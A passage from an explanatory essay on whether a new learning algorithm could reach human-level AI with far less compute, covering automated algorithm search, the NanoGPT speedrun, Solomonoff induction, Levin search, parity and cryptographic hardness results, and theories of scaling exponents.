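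These are aims, and some depart further from current practice than others. A network that predicts the world or learns from experience can still use gradient descent, as AlphaZero did. Program synthesis would be a new way of learning by the definition used here, at least if the system relied mainly on the programs.

The published results from companies in this area are more modest. They include NXAI's work on xLSTM, Sapient's HRM, and the ImageNet experiment by Kerjan and colleagues at Rain AI. No company is known to have used a new learning rule to match a leading model with a tenth of its training compute. Investors are willing to fund the search, which shows that some well-informed people think it could succeed.

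### Machines that search for algorithms

Google's AutoML-Zero, from 2020, searched for learning algorithms automatically, starting with empty programs and adding only basic mathematical operations, such as matrix multiplication. An evolutionary process randomly changed the programs and kept those that learned best on small image-classification tasks. It rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by backpropagation, then added refinements that people had also invented, such as averaging the weights from different points in training.

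This gives Cannell's argument some support, because a search that didn't start from neural networks arrived at them anyway. However, the researchers chose which operations the search could use, including matrix multiplication, which suits neural networks. The tasks were also so small that a method whose advantage appears only at scale would have lost.

In 2025, DeepMind researchers used a more guided search to find a new rule for reinforcement learning. One neural network set the targets for what other networks, playing Atari games, should learn to predict and do. The researchers then adjusted the first network so that the others improved faster. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed rules, including MuZero's, on those games, and it worked well on others that the search hadn't used. The rule is a discovery about what a game-playing system should learn, but the game-playing networks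 still changed their connections by gradient descent.

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and automatic tests to score them. It made one operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. The speedup came from organising the work on the chip better, not from a new way of learning.

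The NanoGPT speedrun is a good place to compare AI systems with people. In this public contest, participants try to train a small GPT-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Many of the early gains came from known techniques, but the contest also produced Muon, an optimiser that developers now use in much larger models. After the first 18 records, no single change saved more than 8%.

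Six AI models have since tried to beat the 78th record, of about 86 seconds, with budgets of up to $10,000 and five days each. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, improved it by about 1.5% and 1%. Experienced contributors estimate that a person needs around 16 hours for each 1%, so the models achieved what a person might in two or three working days. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of which only changed settings such as how long to train or how often to check the loss. The contest's maintainer judged a few ideas good and rejected others because they worked only for this exact target.

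So these models mostly tuned a known method. They are older than the strongest models of late 2026. The task may also have encouraged small changes, because a radical idea would almost certainly start out slower than a program that people had refined for two years. AI can find new methods in other fields, as the 3-SAT and matrix multiplication results showed.

### How AI researchers could change the odds

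AI systems that do research could make the search much wider. A company with 10^26 FLOP available could run a million experiments of 10^20 FLOP each. By the earlier calculation, a new architecture with a thousandfold gain at the largest scale would probably stand out in an experiment of that size. People don't have time to design and analyse a million experiments, but AI systems might. If a much better algorithm exists and its advantage is visible at that scale, AI systems could find it years before people would.

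For the same reason, their failure would be stronger evidence against such an algorithm than earlier failures were. If a search had an 80% chance of finding the algorithm, assuming it exists, and found nothing, someone who had put the probability that it exists at 30% should lower it to 8%.

A million experiments won't give 80% coverage if they are all variations on one idea. Copies of the same model were trained on the same papers and tend to make similar suggestions, and in the speedrun they easily fell into adjusting settings. Scores can also mislead them. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress on the speedrun, but the gains disappeared when people repeated the measurements. A search would be much more informative if its designers deliberately spread it over different ways of learning, gave methods that start badly time to improve, and tested the survivors at larger scales.

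## What theory says about the least compute that learning needs

A proof can settle a question that seventy years of failed searching can leave open. OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication ended the search for an exponent below 9/4, and a similar proof about learning would limit how much compute a better algorithm could save. Theorists have proved a lot about learning since the 1960s, but most of their results concern either the amount of data a learner needs or tasks designed to be hard.

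### An ideal predictor that no computer can run

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict the next item in a sequence:

1. List every computer program whose output begins with the data so far.
2. Give a program that is l bits long a weight of 2^−l, so each extra bit halves the weight.
3. For each possible next item, add up the weights of the programs that print it.

Solomonoff induction is Bayesian inference with every program as a hypothesis and a prior that halves with each extra bit of program length. Suppose the data are 01010101. A program that prints "01" forever might be 20 bits long, and one that prints these eight digits followed by endless 1s might be 30 bits long. The first program gets 1,024 times the weight of the second, so Solomonoff induction strongly favours 0 as the next digit.

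The method learns from very little data. Its total loss on a sequence, in bits, exceeds that of the best computable predictor by at most about the length of that predictor's program. Nobody knows how long the best program for predicting human text is, but if it were 10 gigabytes, the excess over Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens would average at most 0.06 bits per token. According to its own scaling law, Chinchilla was still about 0.36 bits per token above the lowest achievable loss when training ended.

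That comparison suggests an algorithm could learn more from the same text, but it doesn't show how much compute that would take. Using the method exactly would require knowing whether each program will eventually print another item or run forever without doing so. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can work this out for every program.

### A universal search with an enormous constant

In 1973, Leonid Levin found a method that a computer can run. Marcus Hutter's guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces it with two algorithms, A and B, for the same problem. If we don't know which is faster, we can run both at half speed and stop when either finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

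Levin's search does the same with all possible programs, giving a program of length l a 2^−l share of the time. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version for ordinary computers. This version works in rounds, doubling its time budget after each one. It checks every program's output and stops at the first correct answer. If some program of length l solves the problem in T steps, the search needs at most about 2^(l+1) × T steps, however large the problem is.

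| Length of the unknown program | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2,000 |
| 50 bits | 2 × 10^15 |
| 100 bits | 3 × 10^30 |
| 160,000 bits (20 kilobytes) | 10^48,000 |

With the compute that went into GPT-6 Astra, the longest program that Levin's search would be guaranteed to find is 11 bytes, and that program would have to finish in a single step.

Checking also has to be fast, as Hutter stresses in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. Learning meets this condition fairly well, because we can test a model on text that the learner hasn't seen. So Levin's search already matches every undiscovered learning algorithm up to a constant factor. But a thousandfold gain is also a constant factor, so the theorem doesn't settle whether an undiscovered algorithm could need far less compute than today's neural networks.

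A common argument against large gains has the same weakness. Neural networks can represent any circuit, so switching to another universal representation can improve on them by at most a constant factor, but that factor could be 2 or a billion.

Hutter found a variant of universal search that also searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast. It reduces the slowdown factor to barely more than 1, but adds a fixed amount of compute for the proof search. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *The New AI* points out that this amount may also be huge, and that either a large slowdown factor or a large fixed amount of compute can make universal search infeasible.

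A better programming language would help more. If its basic operations could describe the unknown algorithm in only 30 bits, the slowdown would fall to a factor of about two billion. AutoML-Zero used this idea to choose which operations its search could combine, but choosing well is much harder for an algorithm nobody has seen.

### Why there is no free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, show that no learner is best on all possible problems. For example, there are eight three-bit strings, so there are 256 possible rules that label each string 0 or 1. After a learner has seen the labels of six strings, the other two can have any of four combinations of labels. If all 256 rules are equally likely, so are these four combinations. Every learner therefore gets half of the unseen labels right on average, and one that does better on some rules must do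 worse on others.

The theorem averages over all rules equally, and nearly all of them are noise, so it doesn't show that transformers are close to the best learner for our world. Fewer than one in a million long strings of bits have a description more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Human text is much more predictable. With a vocabulary of 32,000 equally likely tokens, each token would carry 15 bits, but the unpredictable part in the Chinchilla law is only about 2.4 bits per token.

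A learner can therefore do far better than chance on text by assuming the right kinds of regularity. An algorithm much better than today's would have to make better assumptions about the world, or use the same assumptions with less calculation. The theorem doesn't rule out either, and it applies only to the mistakes a learner makes, not to the compute it uses.

### Where gradient descent provably loses

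In the parity task, a learner sees random strings of bits, each with a label, and has to find a hidden set of positions. The label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the hidden positions are the first and third of three, then 110 and 011 have the label 1, and 010 has the label 0.

Each example is an equation. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position counts and 0 if it doesn't, and similarly for s₂ and s₃. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the examples give s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₂ = 0, so s₁ and s₃ are both 1. This method, called Gaussian elimination, needs slightly more than 100 examples and about a million steps for strings of 100 bits.

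Improving a guess gradually doesn't work, because a nearly correct guess is right no more often than a random one. The guess "first and second positions" agrees with the true rule only when the second and third bits are equal, which happens half the time.

In Michael Kearns's statistical query model, a learner gets averages over the data instead of individual examples. It can ask, for instance, how often the label is 1 when the first bit is 1, and each answer contains a small error. For parity, these averages reveal almost nothing. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that such a learner can't do much better than trying every possible set of positions, and there are 17 trillion ways to choose 10 positions from 100. The proof relies on no unproven assumptions.

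*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that gradient descent with imprecise gradients is a learner of this kind, because a gradient is an average over examples. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that, besides parity, gradient descent can't efficiently learn some very simple networks from their inputs and outputs, whatever architecture the developer trains. So on at least one task, a different algorithm beats gradient descent by many orders of magnitude, and believers in an undiscovered algorithm expect the same on more useful tasks.

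Real training doesn't fit the model exactly, because it uses small batches of examples and fairly precise arithmetic. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) cites a proof that gradient descent can learn parity with a contrived network that in effect carries out Gaussian elimination. Standard networks still fail in practice once the strings are moderately long.

Gaussian elimination also loses its advantage if a tenth of the labels are wrong, because the equations then contradict each other and the method fails. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) reports that the best known algorithm for noisy parity takes 2^O(n/log n) steps for strings of n bits, barely fewer than trying every possible parity. If the parity depends on only k positions, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with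 Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that every known method takes roughly n raised to a multiple of k steps. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* found that ordinary gradient descent already comes near this limit. Because real data are noisy, parity is weaker evidence that a better general learner exists than the noiseless case suggests.

Letting a learner choose its own examples can save far more compute. Servedio discusses rules that depend on only k of n bits. With random examples, the obvious method is to try every set of k positions, which takes about n^k steps. A learner that chooses its examples can start with two strings that have different labels, change half of the bits in which they differ, and see whether the label changes. By repeatedly halving the differences, it finds one relevant bit among 1,000 in about ten tries. The total effort grows with 2^k instead of n^k.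 For k = 10 and n = 1,000, 2^k is about 1,000 and n^k is 10^30. A person or an AI agent can choose examples by doing experiments, which isn't possible for a model training on a fixed collection of text.

### Tasks that are hard for every learner

Cryptography gives limits on learning that apply to brains, transformers and undiscovered algorithms. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt millions of known messages and use the results as labelled examples of decryption. An efficient algorithm that could learn to decrypt from these examples would break the encryption. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used this argument to prove that certain learning tasks are hard, provided that the encryption is secure.

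One such code relies on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). In a small example, the secret key is the pair (3, 5) and all arithmetic wraps around at 16, as on a clock with 16 hours. To decrypt the message (2, 1; 4), the key's holder calculates 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11 and subtracts it from 4, which gives 9 after wrapping around. Since 9 is closer to 8 than to 0, the hidden bit is 1. The difference between 9 and 8 is deliberate noise. Without it, Gaussian elimination would reveal the key, just as it solves parity.

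*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) shows that even very simple rules can be this hard to learn. The proof adds tables to each encrypted message, listing what every possible piece of the key would contribute to the calculation. Anyone can compute these tables without the key. The correct rule then depends on only a few entries, but the learner doesn't know which ones. If LWE is as hard as cryptographers suppose, learning a decision tree with up to N leaves from N-bit examples takes nearly as long as the best known method, which needs about N^(log N) steps. This holds even if the learner is allowed to predict the labels with something other than a tree.

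These examples come from an encryption scheme, which was designed to hide its pattern. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such theorems show only that some assumption about the data is necessary, not that practical neural networks are unlearnable. Vardi leaves open whether the same rules are hard to learn from uniformly random strings.

Hard problems often have easy cases or good approximate answers. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is hard in general, but programs can find routes through millions of cities that are within 2–3% of the shortest. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow finds it difficult to name a real-world problem, other than breaking codes, that would still need P = NP. People can't learn to decrypt from examples, so an AI could match every human ability without being able to do that.

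### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 removed the support for a few results about learning, but not for the main ones.

| Result | Learners it limits | What it assumes | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity from statistical queries | Those that use only approximate averages | Nothing unproven | None |
| Learning to decrypt | All efficient learners | The code is secure | None known |
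| Simple logical rules, from random k-SAT | All efficient learners | No polynomial-time method recognises random unsatisfiable formulas | None, as the new algorithm is much slower than that |
| Some bounds on learning small formulas and decision trees | Those that must give their answer as a formula or tree | Exponential-time hardness of SAT | Loses its support |

The results in the last row matter least here, because a neural network doesn't have to express what it learns as a short formula. They may also be true, since Fortnow points out that a false hypothesis can have true consequences, and Brunner and colleagues show that a weaker hypothesis still supports the usual way of deriving lower bounds.

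OpenAI's new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't contradict Vardi's assumption either. In that version of LWE, the secret key alone takes 2n log n bits, so a 3-SAT formula for finding it needs at least that many variables. With that many variables, the algorithm would take far more than 2^n steps, and the assumption rules out only methods that take far fewer than 2^n.

Assumptions used to prove that learning is hard have failed before. In 2014 Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz used a new assumption about random puzzles to prove that several learning problems are hard. Other researchers soon found an efficient algorithm that showed the assumption was false. Researchers later proved some of the results again from weaker assumptions.

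### Whether the data fix the scaling exponent

Theories of scaling laws come closer to current practice, because they try to explain how fast a language model's loss falls. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Words far apart are less strongly related than neighbouring words. Suppose the correlation between two tokens falls as distance^−β.
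2. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√P. A learner can therefore detect real ones only up to a distance of about P^(1/2β).
3. The next token becomes easier to predict with more context. Suppose the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as context^−γ.
4. Combining these, the loss above its floor falls as P^(−γ/2β).

With the invented values β = 1 and γ = 0.5, a hundred times as much text lets the learner use ten times as much context, and the avoidable loss falls by a factor of 3.2. The theory closely matched the measured results for transformers trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles.

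If this is right, every algorithm that learns by detecting such correlations has the same exponent, and a better one can only shift the line. But a learner might find distant relationships another way. In the parity problem, no single bit correlates with the label, yet Gaussian elimination finds the rule. The theory also predicts how loss depends on data rather than compute, and two learners with the same data could use very different amounts of compute per token.

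*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that the exponents come from how networks work and hardly depend on the details of the data. It traces one exponent to softmax, the formula that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, because softmax makes confident predictions slow to learn. On this account, loss falls with an exponent of about 1/3 in both model size and training data. If developers increase the two in equal proportion, each grows as the square root of compute, so the exponent for compute is about 1/6. Changing the architecture or data would affect only the coefficient.

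If this explanation is right, an algorithm that worked without softmax and trained differently from today's networks could have a steeper line. Neither explanation, in its simplest form, fits the shallower line that Gundlach and colleagues measured for LSTMs.

Even if the exponent is fixed, a better algorithm could need far less compute by lowering the coefficient, and none of these theories sets a lower limit on the coefficient. When loss falls as the sixth root of compute, cutting the coefficient by a factor of 3.2 reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss about a thousandfold, and cutting it by a factor of 10 reduces that compute a millionfold.

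### The gap between proof and practice

A learner has to read its data and store what it learns, and counting only those operations gives some idea of how low the minimum compute could be. A lifetime of 10^10 tokens, at 15 bits each, is 1.5 × 10^11 bits. Byrnes's higher estimate of what an adult brain stores is 100 gigabytes, or 8 × 10^11 bits. Reading and writing that much takes about 10^12 one-bit operations. An RTX 4090 performs 10^12 FLOP in about a hundredth of a second.

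The middle estimate of the compute used in a human lifetime is 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10^27. A human-level learner that needed only about 10^12 FLOP would be very surprising, because it would have almost no compute for comparing one experience with another. But no theorem rules out one that needs 10^15 or 10^20 FLOP.

It is hard to prove that learning can't be fast, partly because P versus NP is still open. Servedio explains that if P equals NP, a fast algorithm could find a small circuit that fits the examples whenever one exists, and with a moderate number of examples that circuit would predict new cases well. A proof that no fast algorithm can learn small circuits in general would therefore also prove that P and NP differ.

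A proof of that kind still wouldn't settle how much compute a human-level AI needs. OpenAI could find the exact exponent of matrix multiplication because the problem is precisely defined. To prove a similar limit for AI, a theorist would have to specify exactly what data the learner gets and what it must do afterwards, and nobody has defined general intelligence that precisely.
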